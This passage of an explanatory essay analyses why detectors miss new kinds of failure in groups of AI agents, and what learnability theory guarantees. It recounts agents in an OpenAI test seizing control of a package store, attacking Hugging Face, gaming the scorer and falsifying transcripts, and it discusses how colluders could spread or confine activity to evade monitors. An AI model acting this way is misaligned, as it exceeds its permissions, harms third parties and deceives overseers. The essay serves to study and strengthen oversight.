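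Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents gained control of parts of its production systems. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, accounted for most of the rest.

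The board let agents do things they could not have done alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they warn that these tools were often unreliable and that a small part of the activity is missing from their data.

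Even the two reports describe the failure slightly differently. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. A fine taxonomy might put these in separate categories, while a coarser one would group both as cheating on a test.

OpenAI had left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before acting, but had focused them more on internal coding work than on research runs. Conventional security monitoring raised several alarms.

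On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable, and another alert followed on 5 July. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the methods the agents had used. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance.

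The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents that had previously left notes in files were leaving them in folder names. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert on 19 July about unusual account activity led OpenAI to discover the next day that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed the earlier signs and failed to act on them.

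These facts don't show that a learned detector examined the attack and failed to recognise it. OpenAI had turned off some of its detectors for the test and aimed others mostly at different work. When an alarm went off before the attack, people either decided the run could continue or fixed one route and restarted the tests.

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had already studied this failure in detail, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next new one. Checking the claim was also outside METR's remit. Fortune (2026) is more sceptical, quoting Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the investigation, who found that AI analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or missed important details. But explaining what happened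 in more than a thousand very long transcripts is harder than noticing something suspicious in one of them, so his experience is only indirect evidence against the monitoring.

It is also unclear how new the failure was. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, but agents had been leaving notes for each other in the package store during training since May, and a team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity late that month. A precedent like this helps a supervised detector only if someone recognises it as a failure and adds it to the training data.

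The incident also shows drift within a single model. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious forms rose sharply. An early sample would have given a reasonable idea of how often agents would communicate without permission later in the run, but a poor idea of how serious that communication would become.

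How an attack by 700 agents is counted also affects the Good-Turing estimate. Adding it to the invented log of 200 as one incident of a new kind raises the estimate from 6% to 13/201, or 6.5%. Adding a separate entry for each agent lowers it to 12/900, or 1.3%, even though the attack hasn't made other new kinds of failure less likely. Operators should therefore count incidents instead of traces when one failure spreads through a group.

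### Are new kinds of failure the norm?

The evidence doesn't suggest that most failures are of a new kind (q above one half) in a group of agents whose models, tools and tasks stay the same. In Pitre and colleagues' data, people described errors outside the fine categories only 6.6% of the time, and new categories became very rare after a few hundred failures. Sorting failures into very fine categories can push the estimate of q above one half, but many of the "new" failures may then be variants that a detector would catch anyway.

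The label is easier to justify when someone moves a detector to a very different system, such as between the two systems in Zhang and colleagues' study that shared no failure type. Most updates to an existing system are probably less drastic. q would stay above one half only if changes replaced most of the sources of failure before engineers had recorded the previous ones. This could happen in a company that often swaps models and keeps connecting its agents to new partners, but that is a guess without dated failure logs.

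Even when q is small, a large system can have many failures of new kinds. If an operator records 1,000 separate failures a year and q is 3%, about 30 will be of kinds the detector has no examples of.

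## Why does a trained detector pass over unfamiliar patterns?

Whether a detector catches any of those 30 failures depends on the scores it gives them. Training determines the scores only for runs like those in the training data, and for other runs they follow from the formula the engineers chose.

Consider an invented detector with two features: the number of repeated messages in a run, and the number of times one agent contradicts another. Its training data contain normal runs and two kinds of failure, loops and quarrels. The engineers fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and get

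score = logistic(1.2 × repeated messages + 0.9 × contradictions − 6),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They set the alarm threshold at 0.5.

| Run | Repeated messages | Contradictions | Weighted sum − 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 8 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| Quarrel | 1 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Normal run | 1 | 1 | −3.9 | 0.02 |
| Two agents quietly approve each other's purchases | 1 | 0 | −4.8 | 0.008 |

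The pact in the last row is a new kind of failure. Its two agents rarely contradict each other or repeat themselves, so the run scores below the normal one. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because the normal run sets off the alarm at 0.02 and the pact only at 0.008. At 0.008, the only runs that don't raise an alarm are those with no repeated messages and at most one contradiction. A run in which every agent has crashed and sends nothing would be among them, since it scores 0.002, the lowest the formula can produce.

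Another formula could fit the same data but give different results on other runs. A rule that raises an alarm at six or more repeated messages, or six or more contradictions, agrees with the logistic formula on the loop, the quarrel and the normal run. On a run with four of each, the logistic formula gives 0.92 and the rule raises no alarm. The training data contain no such run, so we can't tell from them which is right. There are formal limits on how far any training method can overcome this problem.

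The purchase pact could escape a detector for any of four reasons, and each needs a different repair. (A person can also dismiss a correct alarm, but then the detector hasn't missed anything.)

### Nobody recorded the evidence

If two agents make a deal through an unlogged channel, a detector that works from the trace has no evidence of the deal unless it leaves some other mark in the trace.

Agents can also falsify the record themselves. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack. They made the transcripts show one command while they ran another, because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. All the falsification METR found was small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors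 receive. It isn't clear whether the two statements cover the same transcripts.

Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that when agents from two companies negotiate or exchange data, neither company can follow the whole exchange, because half of it happens on the other's system.

The fix is to log the missing channel, keep the logs where agents can't edit them, and agree with partner companies to share traces. Retraining on the old traces wouldn't help, because they don't include that channel.

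### The features leave the evidence out

Perhaps more often, the approvals are in the trace but the detector doesn't use them. The detector in the table counts only repeated messages and contradictions, so no choice of weights would let it distinguish the pact from a harmonious normal run.

This problem is particularly common when a monitor scores each agent separately. Suppose ten agents each approve 12 purchases a day and have 12 of their own approved. Normally, each agent spreads its approvals over the other nine. If agents A and B make a pact to use all 12 of their approvals on each other, every agent still gives 12 approvals and receives 12. A monitor that scores agents by these daily totals therefore has the same recall on the pact as its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than raising alarms at random. A simple table of who approved whose purchases would expose the pact.

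Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a general version of this. For any detector that judges one message at a time,

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ the total variation distance between harmful and normal messages.

The total variation distance is the largest gap between an event's probabilities under two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the distance between the distributions of normal and harmful messages is 0.05, and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of normal messages, recall on harmful messages can't exceed 10%. At that false alarm rate, only changing what the detector receives can raise the limit, not using a larger model or more training data.

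Hu and Wang tested this on cases where the harm exists only when several agents' contributions are combined. In one test, they used a learned detector that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 when individual messages contained suspicious clues, but fell to about 0.50 after the researchers removed them. Joining the messages into one long text left it at about 0.50, so giving a detector more text isn't enough. A score for whether the messages could be grouped and ordered into a single object reached an AUROC of 1.000.

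That perfect score shows that the evidence was available, but it is a weaker guide to whether an operator would have found it. Hu and Wang knew what sort of object to look for, and their main experiments used one family of harmful code, always split into three parts. They describe finding the right representation as the main open problem, especially for harms that don't involve code.

This can happen even when no agent hides anything. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how single false statements spread through groups of agents. In its model, each agent that already relies on the error has a fixed chance per round of passing it on. A chance of 0.37 best fitted the experiments on groups without a central agent. At that rate, an agent that reads messages from four such agents has a probability of 1 − 0.63^4, or about 84%, of adopting the error in that round. Each message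 may look like ordinary agreement. The share of agents relying on the false statement rises from round to round, but a monitor can calculate that share only by comparing agents.

Unfamiliar patterns can also go unnoticed because of how a company divides its work. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a customer-service operation with 45 agents in three departments, each with its own monitoring team and its own idea of normal behaviour. In its example, a pattern that spans all three departments can stay hidden because no system compares them.

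Group-level features are the natural fix. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, calculates a "coalition advantage" from a group's actions, based on regret, the gap between the outcome the agents reached and the best one available. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of an activation probe for each agent into one test of whether any subgroup is colluding.

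Combining the results is hard because the monitor doesn't know which subgroup to test. One method that Rose and colleagues discuss calculates a likelihood ratio for each possible subgroup and averages them. The ratio is how many times more probable the observations are if that subgroup colludes than if nobody does. Ten agents form 1,013 possible subgroups of two or more, so a ratio of 5,000 for one colluding pair adds only about 5 to the average. Testing only the 45 pairs raises that to about 111, but the test may then be worse at detecting larger groups. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength.

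A detector that monitors a whole group of agents can still lack the feature needed to catch a particular failure. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) criticises most monitoring tools for analysing each agent separately. Its own system follows the whole sequence of agents, using features such as running time, token counts and numerical summaries of the text. The paper acknowledges that this system doesn't explicitly model failures to verify work, which might show up only indirectly, for instance as a change in running time. If two agents agreed to approve purchases without checking them, the system might detect unusually quick reviews, but the agents could avoid this by taking their time.

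### Training gave the evidence no weight

Suppose the engineers add a third feature, the number of purchases that two agents approved for each other. The pact's value for this feature is 12. Whether the feature helps depends on the training data.

Logistic regression adjusts each weight according to the sum, over all training examples, of (score − label) × feature value, where the label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a normal run. If the agents in the training data never bought anything, the new feature is 0 in every example, and so is the sum. The weight stays at its starting value, usually 0, and the pact still scores 0.008. The weight also tends to end up near 0 if mutual approvals were equally common in failed and normal runs, because the feature then doesn't help distinguish them.

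Large neural networks have a further problem because training shapes their features as well as their weights. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features were from those of the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' features were close to those of the cats. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a classifier maps each class to essentially one code word and loses most other information about the input.

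*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. It treats training as a trade-off between predicting the label well and retaining as little information about the input as possible. If all the training images are X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to identify the disease, so the best solution discards that information. The proof assumes full compression, which real networks may not reach, but the failure can still be large in practice. When models trained on medical images had to tell those images from handwritten digits, their false-positive rate was 53% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

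A detector trained without failure labels can still miss unfamiliar patterns. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that such a network also discards information its training objective doesn't require, although these methods can do well on common test sets.

These experiments used images, so the percentages don't carry over to agent traces, but the underlying reason still applies. Keeping information about who approves whose purchases doesn't help a detector do what it was trained to do, which is to separate loops and quarrels from normal runs.

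Li and colleagues also measured how much evidence that an image is new survives training. They took features from four image models and trained a second classifier on examples of both familiar and new images, although a real detector wouldn't have the new ones. Even this classifier couldn't cleanly separate the two on the harder test sets, so some of the evidence was missing from the features. In other cases the evidence was present, but irrelevant features obscured it. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one new set of images made detection worse on others, so engineers couldn't have chosen them in advance.

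After a miss, an operator could run a similar test by staging runs of the missed failure and training a new classifier on the detector's existing features. If the classifier separates these runs from fresh normal ones, the detector needs new weights. If it doesn't, the features probably need to change, although a handful of staged runs may be too few to tell.

Retraining with examples of a new failure can repair a missing weight, but only after the detector has missed that failure once. Yang and colleagues tried a repair that needs no such examples. They added a second check based on features from a model that was trained on many sorts of images and had kept the relevant information. Used alone, and again at a true-positive rate of 95%, a check of this sort had a false-positive rate of 0.9% on images from outside the training domain, but 79.7% on unfamiliar classes within it. A new failure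 in an existing group of agents seems more like an unfamiliar class in a familiar domain, so general-purpose features may help least with these failures, which are the most important ones for an operator to catch.

### The score rises but stays below the threshold

Sometimes the detector does learn a little about the new failure from its training data. Suppose the data included a few cases of undue favours between agents, and the detector learned a weight of 0.3 for mutual approvals. The 12 approvals in the pact then add 3.6 to the weighted sum, which raises the score from 0.008 to 0.23. That is well above the normal run's 0.02 but still below the threshold of 0.5.

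This miss is the easiest to fix. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the pact without flagging the normal run in the table, but it would also flag any other normal runs that score between 0.2 and 0.5.

A detector can have a good AUROC despite such misses, since AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Das and colleagues in which colluding agents learned that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked runs almost as well as before, but recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

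Evidence too weak to raise an alarm in any one round may be strong enough over several. Rose and colleagues' method multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive rounds and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run to at most α. With α at 1%, the product has to reach 100. If each round's observations are twice as probable under collusion as under honest behaviour, the product is 64 after six rounds and 128 after seven, so the alarm comes in round seven. The guarantee depends on having the right probabilities for honest behaviour, which isn't easy with language models.

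Accumulating evidence in this way helps detect one of the behaviours that Arora expects current monitors to miss, which is slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm. It doesn't help when the features or weights are missing, because each ratio then stays at about 1 and the product doesn't reach 100, however many ratios are multiplied.

### Some new failures look familiar to the detector

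A detector can give a high score to a new kind of failure. Suppose that, for the first time, two agents compete for the last free slot on a shared server, repeating their requests six times and contradicting each other twice. Although nobody has labelled such a case, the detector in the table gives this run 0.95 because it resembles a loop and a quarrel in the features the detector uses.

A detector can also miss a kind of failure it was trained on. Loops are in the training data, but if two looping agents reword every message, the count of repeated messages might be 1 and the score 0.008. A person would recognise the loop immediately. The score depends on how closely the case resembles the training examples in the detector's features, and a person's sense of what is new can be a poor guide to that.

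The attack on Hugging Face may resemble the server example. Arora says that none of the agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger appeared only at the group level. OpenAI's tests suggest otherwise, at least for the attack itself. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions, and OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Although an attack by a group of agents was new, it involved the familiar tactic of using someone else's credentials.

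OpenAI ran these preliminary experiments itself after the event, and the reviewer isn't a detector trained on recorded failures of agent groups. OpenAI also says that its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in the test as unsafe. But the test consisted of breaking into programs, so such an alarm might not have distinguished the attack on Hugging Face from the work the agents were supposed to do.

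In a more controlled example, Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude, then tested them on games of blackjack in which agents used public signals to help each other count cards. Although the tasks have little in common on the surface, the best method of combining the probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for each of four language models. Monitors that read only the transcript, without examples of the signalling, failed to separate the colluding games from the honest ones. The best method varied, so an operator who had to choose one beforehand would probably have done somewhat worse.

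One possible explanation is that an instruction to collude leaves similar traces inside a model whatever the task, in which case the probes might be responding to the instruction instead of the collusion. When Rose and colleagues tried the probes on environments where collusion emerged without instructions, the probes transferred only partially. In one of those environments, agents explicitly mentioned their coordination in just 2 of 229 collusive runs, so a monitor reading the transcripts would also have had little evidence of collusion.

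## Can any detector be guaranteed to catch unseen kinds of failure?

No method can guarantee that a detector will catch new kinds of failure while limiting false alarms, without assuming something about what those failures look like. The limit on false alarms is necessary because a detector that raises an alarm on every run will catch every new kind of failure, but nobody could use it.

At a fixed threshold, a detector divides all possible patterns of behaviour into those it flags and those it doesn't. It misses any failure whose pattern it doesn't flag, however often that failure occurs. Suppose 1,000 patterns never appeared in the training data, the detector flags 150 of them, and 20 of the 1,000 are failures. If nothing distinguishes the failures from the 980 harmless patterns, any 20 of the 1,000 are equally likely to be the failures. On average, the detector then catches three of the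 failures and flags 147 of the harmless patterns, or 15% of each. A detector that flags a different 150 does equally well on average, however it was trained.

This is a no-free-lunch argument. All detectors that flag the same number of unfamiliar patterns perform equally well when averaged over every way the failures could be distributed among those patterns. A detector can do better only if the patterns it flags are more likely to be failures than the ones it doesn't. Expected recall rises to about 41% if they are four times as likely, and falls to about 4% if they are a quarter as likely.

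Operators usually measure the false-alarm rate on familiar runs, so the rate they measure isn't the 15%. A detector could raise false alarms on only 1% of familiar normal runs and still flag all 1,000 unfamiliar patterns. It would catch all 20 new failures, but it would also flag the 980 harmless patterns.

### Exact knowledge of normal running

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result that doesn't treat all patterns alike. The result holds even when the detector can use the exact distribution of normal runs. A detector reduces each run to a single score, and different runs can usually get the same score. When they can, some distribution of failures differs from normal runs but produces exactly the same distribution of scores, so the detector's recall on those failures equals its false-alarm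 rate at every threshold.

The example has two features that vary independently, each following a bell curve. For a group of agents, these could be the rates of messages and tool calls, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The detector flags runs with a low probability density, which here depends only on a run's distance from the average. Suppose a failure makes the two rates equal without changing that distance, so that a run at (0.2, 1.4) moves to (1, 1). A hundred failed runs would form an obvious straight line on a plot, but a detector that judges one run at a time by its density does no better than chance.

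A detector that flags runs with nearly equal rates would catch all of these failures. But if another failure raises both rates by five standard deviations, the difference between them does not change, and this detector's recall is no higher than its false-alarm rate. The density-based detector would catch nearly every such case. Zhang and her co-authors conclude that engineers have to specify which failures they care about before they can say that one score is better than another.

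### When more data can help

A guarantee might still be possible for a narrower range of failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, work out which ranges allow one. In their setting, a detector trains only on familiar runs, which may have several labels, such as "normal", "loop" and "quarrel". It then has to label new runs correctly or mark them as unfamiliar. In the simplest version, the only familiar label is "normal", and the detector's risk is

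R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h).

Here h is the detector, R_in is its false-alarm rate, R_out is the share of unfamiliar runs it misses, and α is the weight on unfamiliar runs, such as their share of all runs. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, some training method brings the expected risk ever closer to the lowest its family of detectors can reach. One rate of convergence must hold for every combination of normal and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

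Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires the following condition for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

min R(h) = (1 − α) × min R_in(h) + α × min R_out(h).

(Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, a value that detectors may approach without reaching.) A different detector can achieve each minimum on the right side. A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, and one that always raises an alarm has no misses, so the right side is zero if the family includes both. The condition then requires a single detector with practically no errors of either kind.

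No detector can be guaranteed to catch unseen kinds of failure if those failures overlap at all with normal runs. Suppose quick mutual approvals occur in 10% of normal runs, where they are honest, and in 40% of runs with a new kind of failure. Suppose also that the detector classifies all other runs correctly.

| α | Risk if it flags quick approvals | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
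| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The better choice depends on α. More training data can't settle which is better, because the data contain only normal runs and are the same in both rows. Fang and colleagues prove that if every combination of distributions is possible, detection isn't learnable for any family of detectors in which at least two flag different inputs. They prove a similar theorem for AUROC.

A detector may still be useful in practice even when the problem is "not learnable". In this example, a detector that always flags quick approvals has a risk within 0.10 of the best choice for any α. The theorem means that more normal data won't close the gap, but an operator might find it acceptable.

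Detection can remain unlearnable even if new failures never overlap with normal runs. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of detectors that meet three conditions. The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its detectors can split into normal and abnormal in every possible way. For every input, the family includes a detector that flags it, and there is no limit to how many different inputs a detector in the family may accept as normal. Neural networks of a fixed size typically meet all three conditions when inputs can vary continuously.

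For AUROC, the limit depends on d, the VC dimension of the comparisons that the family can make between pairs of inputs. Under a similar mild assumption, detection isn't learnable once there are at least (28d + 14) × log(14d + 7) possible inputs. For d = 10, that is about 1,470 inputs. Three agents with five tools each can produce far more, with 5.8 × 10^11 possible sequences of ten tool calls.

Detection is learnable if normal and failing inputs don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the family of detectors can represent almost every way of sorting them. A detector can then memorise the patterns seen in normal runs and flag every other pattern. It never misses a failure whose pattern can't occur in a normal run. Its false-alarm rate is the missing mass, which is the probability that a new normal run produces a pattern not seen before. An operator can estimate this with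 the Good-Turing method. If 800 patterns occurred exactly once in 10,000 normal runs, about 8% of future normal runs would raise an alarm.

The drawback is that this can require a lot of data. If normal runs fell evenly across 5.8 × 10^11 sequences, the operator would need about three times that many runs to bring the false-alarm rate down to 5%. Real runs cluster on far fewer sequences, and coarser descriptions reduce the number further. But coarser descriptions are also more likely to be identical for a failure and a normal run.

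Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable even with infinitely many possible inputs. For example, this holds if a family of limited complexity contains a perfect detector, and if neither normal runs nor failures are concentrated in extremely small regions of the feature space. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

### How far from normal must a failure be?

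Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine whether these negative results come from too strict a requirement. Under uniform learnability, engineers can say in advance how many training runs will be enough for any of the possible distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the training method must eventually reach the required accuracy but may need more data for some distributions than for others.

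Even this weaker guarantee is impossible if the only assumption is that new failures don't overlap with normal runs. For example, a failure might always produce one particular number between 0 and 1 that normal runs never produce. A million normal runs leave almost every number unseen, so we can't tell from them which one is the failure. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses a family of detectors that each accept every number except one. The family's VC dimension is only 1, so the difficulty doesn't come from complicated detectors. The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a good detector can be learned from any family that contains a perfect one and is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

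They also show that no training method can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping distributions. When α is 0.1, this bound is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 risk of a detector that never raises an alarm.

A guarantee is possible if every possible failure is more than a known distance τ from every possible normal run. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a recorded normal run and flag the rest. It never misses a new failure, even with little data, and its false-alarm rate falls as the operator records more normal runs. Other assumptions work too, as this summary of Garov and Chaudhuri's results shows.

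| Assumption | Learnable? | With an amount of data fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known τ | Yes | Yes, if normal runs stay within a region of known size |
| No overlap, and the density of normal runs or of failures changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on size |
| No overlap, and normal runs fill a convex region | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
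| The same, and the normal runs have a density | Yes | Not with two or more features |

A convex region contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. If normal runs fill a convex region, a detector can accept everything that lies between recorded normal runs. This works badly if nearly all normal runs lie on the edge of a circle, because the shape formed by joining any finite number of points on the edge leaves out most of the edge. Requiring the distribution of normal runs to have a density rules this out, because the edge then has zero probability.

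The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose one feature of normal runs covers a range ten times as wide as τ. We can split the range into ten cells of width τ. The detector accepts a whole cell once it has one recorded run in that cell. With 74 recordings, the expected false-alarm rate is below 5%, no matter how normal runs are distributed across the cells. With ten such features, the cells must be narrow enough for their diagonals to fit within τ. That makes 32 cells along each feature, or about 10^15 in total, and the same guarantee requires around 8 × 10^15 recordings. Real data may need far fewer, but only if they have structure that this calculation ignores.

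The more basic problem is that the operator has to know τ before seeing the failure. In the earlier example of a detector that counts repeated messages and contradictions, the pact between two purchasing agents scored (1, 0) and the normal run (1, 1), a distance of only 1. Both features are whole numbers, so with τ below 1 the detector would have to flag every combination it hadn't recorded. It would still miss the pact if any normal run had also scored (1, 0). Better features might increase the distance, but nobody can measure it for a failure that hasn't happened yet.

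### Is an unlikely run a bad run?

Many methods assume that failures are improbable under a model of normal running. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can depend on the scale engineers use, even if their model is perfect. For a continuous feature, density is probability per unit, so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there. If an invertible function f converts x to a new scale, then

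density at f(x) on the new scale = density at x on the old scale ÷ |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale at x. Suppose the time an agent takes to review a purchase has density e^(−t), where t is in minutes.

| Review time | Density in minutes | Density in log minutes | Density in percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 minutes | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
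| 5 minutes | 0.0067 | 0.034 | 1 |

A review lasting 0.6 seconds looks the most normal of the three when time is measured in minutes and the most suspicious on a logarithmic scale, while by percentile rank none of them stands out. All three scales carry the same information about the reviews. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, every density has a change of scale that makes it uniform. They also show how to build one that reverses the ranking of events by density. They argue that, with unlimited data, the verdict on an event shouldn't depend on the choice of scale.

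That principle is contested. According to appliedAI TransferLab, a machine-learning group, reviewers for the ICLR conference rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with the principle. A reasonable reply is that the choice of scale reflects knowledge. An engineer who uses log minutes because instant reviews worry her has given the detector useful information. But this reply supports Le Lan and Dinh's practical advice to make such assumptions explicit.

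Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that the argument doesn't apply to failures that normal running could never produce. These failures have zero density on every scale, so no change of scale can rank them above normal runs, and a perfect density model would catch them all. But real models do badly on such cases. Models trained on pictures of clothing, for example, assign higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Zhang and her co-authors attribute this to errors in the models, and show that tiny errors would be enough to cause it.

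Suppose a system produces a million equally likely patterns when it runs normally, and a new kind of failure produces 100 other patterns. A model wrongly assigns 0.01% of its probability to the failure patterns, split evenly among them, and splits the rest evenly among the normal patterns. Each failure pattern then gets a slightly higher probability than any normal pattern. A detector that flags the least probable patterns therefore has an AUROC of 0, although the model would generate a failure only once in 10,000 samples on average. The average negative log-likelihood, the standard measure of how well the model fits new normal data, rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156. An operator who tests the model on normal runs would almost certainly not notice the difference.

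If failures do overlap with normal runs, a more accurate model of normal runs can be a worse detector. In one experiment, Zhang and her co-authors treated an existing image model as the true distribution and trained a second model on 40,000 of its samples. The second model, an imperfect copy, separated the first model's images from celebrity photographs with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first model itself.

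It is hard to establish whether the overlap exists. The researchers consider it reasonable to assume that clothing and digits don't overlap, but admit that nobody can test this. For language agents, the assumption looks doubtful for at least some failures, because two honest agents could exchange the same approvals, in the same words, as two colluding agents.

### Testing for an unknown group of colluders

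Suppose an operator knows what collusion looks like in a single agent, but not which agents are colluding. For one exact alternative, such as "agents 3 and 7 collude and their scores rise by 2", a test based on the likelihood ratio for that alternative has the highest possible recall at any given false-alarm rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A test that is best against every alternative at once is called "uniformly most powerful". Rose and colleagues know of no such test for an unknown subgroup and think it likely that none exists.

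They explain why using the example of one agent observed over many rounds. The agent's highest score is the best statistic if it colludes in very few rounds but gives a strong signal when it does, while the sum of its scores is best if it colludes in almost every round but the signal is faint. The same conflict arises across agents. For example, a system might have 100 agents whose scores, when honest, are independent and follow a standard bell curve, with each test set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal runs.

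| Collusion | Recall using the highest score | Recall using the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, scores raised by 4 | 95% | 20% |
| 50 agents, scores raised by 0.5 | 15% | 80% |

Two loud colluders barely move a sum of 100 scores, and 50 quiet ones rarely push any single score above the threshold.

A common compromise is the generalised likelihood-ratio test, which uses the subgroup that best explains the data. Rose and colleagues show that its form depends on what engineers assume. If they assume that exactly one score rises above a known normal level, the test reduces to checking the highest score. If they assume that a known number k of agents have scores raised by the same amount, it compares the average of the k highest scores with the average of the rest. Both derivations also assume that the scores are independent, which is unlikely when agents read each other's messages.

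The lack of a single best test may be only a minor problem. An operator could run both tests in the table, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and raise an alarm if either one does. The combined false-alarm rate would be at most 5%, and recall would be at least 91% for the two loud colluders and 70% for the 50 quiet ones. The loss of recall would be modest compared with the loss from choosing the wrong test. But the combination only helps with collusion that raises the scores. If a new kind of collusion leaves them unchanged, adding or comparing them differently won't reveal it.

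### Do worst cases matter?

One could object that these theorems concern the worst failures imaginable, while operators face the ones that actually occur. Ordinary supervised learning has no-free-lunch theorems too, yet it works well on many problems because real data have structure. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly note that detectors of unfamiliar inputs perform reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data may have convenient properties or be closer to an average case than to the worst one.

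This objection is largely right. The theorems don't imply that recall on the next new failure will be low. Some failures burn through a budget or flood a channel with messages, and almost any sensible detector would catch them. The worst case matters more when agents adapt to the monitor. Colluders could spread their activity thinly over many agents if they knew the monitor checked only the highest score, or confine it to two agents if they knew it checked only the sum. Rose and colleagues describe this as a contest in which the operator picks a test and the agents pick the behaviour that defeats it. They warn that the contest may have no solution unless something limits what the agents can change.

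But if a detector does well because real failures have a property that makes them easy to detect, its guarantee depends on new failures having that property too. Someone has to state the property and check whether it holds. For example, the detector may rely on new failures lying far from normal runs in the features it uses, which could be true for budget overruns and false for quiet collusion between agents.

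An operator can partly test such a claim. Suppose the log contains 20 kinds of failure, and the operator measures how close each kind comes to any recorded normal run, using features that engineers chose without looking at those failures. If the next kind arises in the same way as the first 20, the chance that it comes closer to a normal run than all of them is 1 in 21, or about 5%. A detector that flags everything at least as far from the normal runs as the closest of the 20 would have about a 95% chance of catching the next kind. The operator could use new normal runs to check whether the false-alarm rate was tolerable.

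This is a real guarantee, but it depends on the assumption that the next kind of failure resembles a random draw from the same source. The log contains only failures that somebody noticed, and those closest to normal running are the easiest to overlook. A new model or partner company may also bring failures from a different source. The retraining test described earlier is a more direct check, since it measures recall on a kind of failure left out of the training data.

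## How much do detectors lose on unseen kinds of failure?

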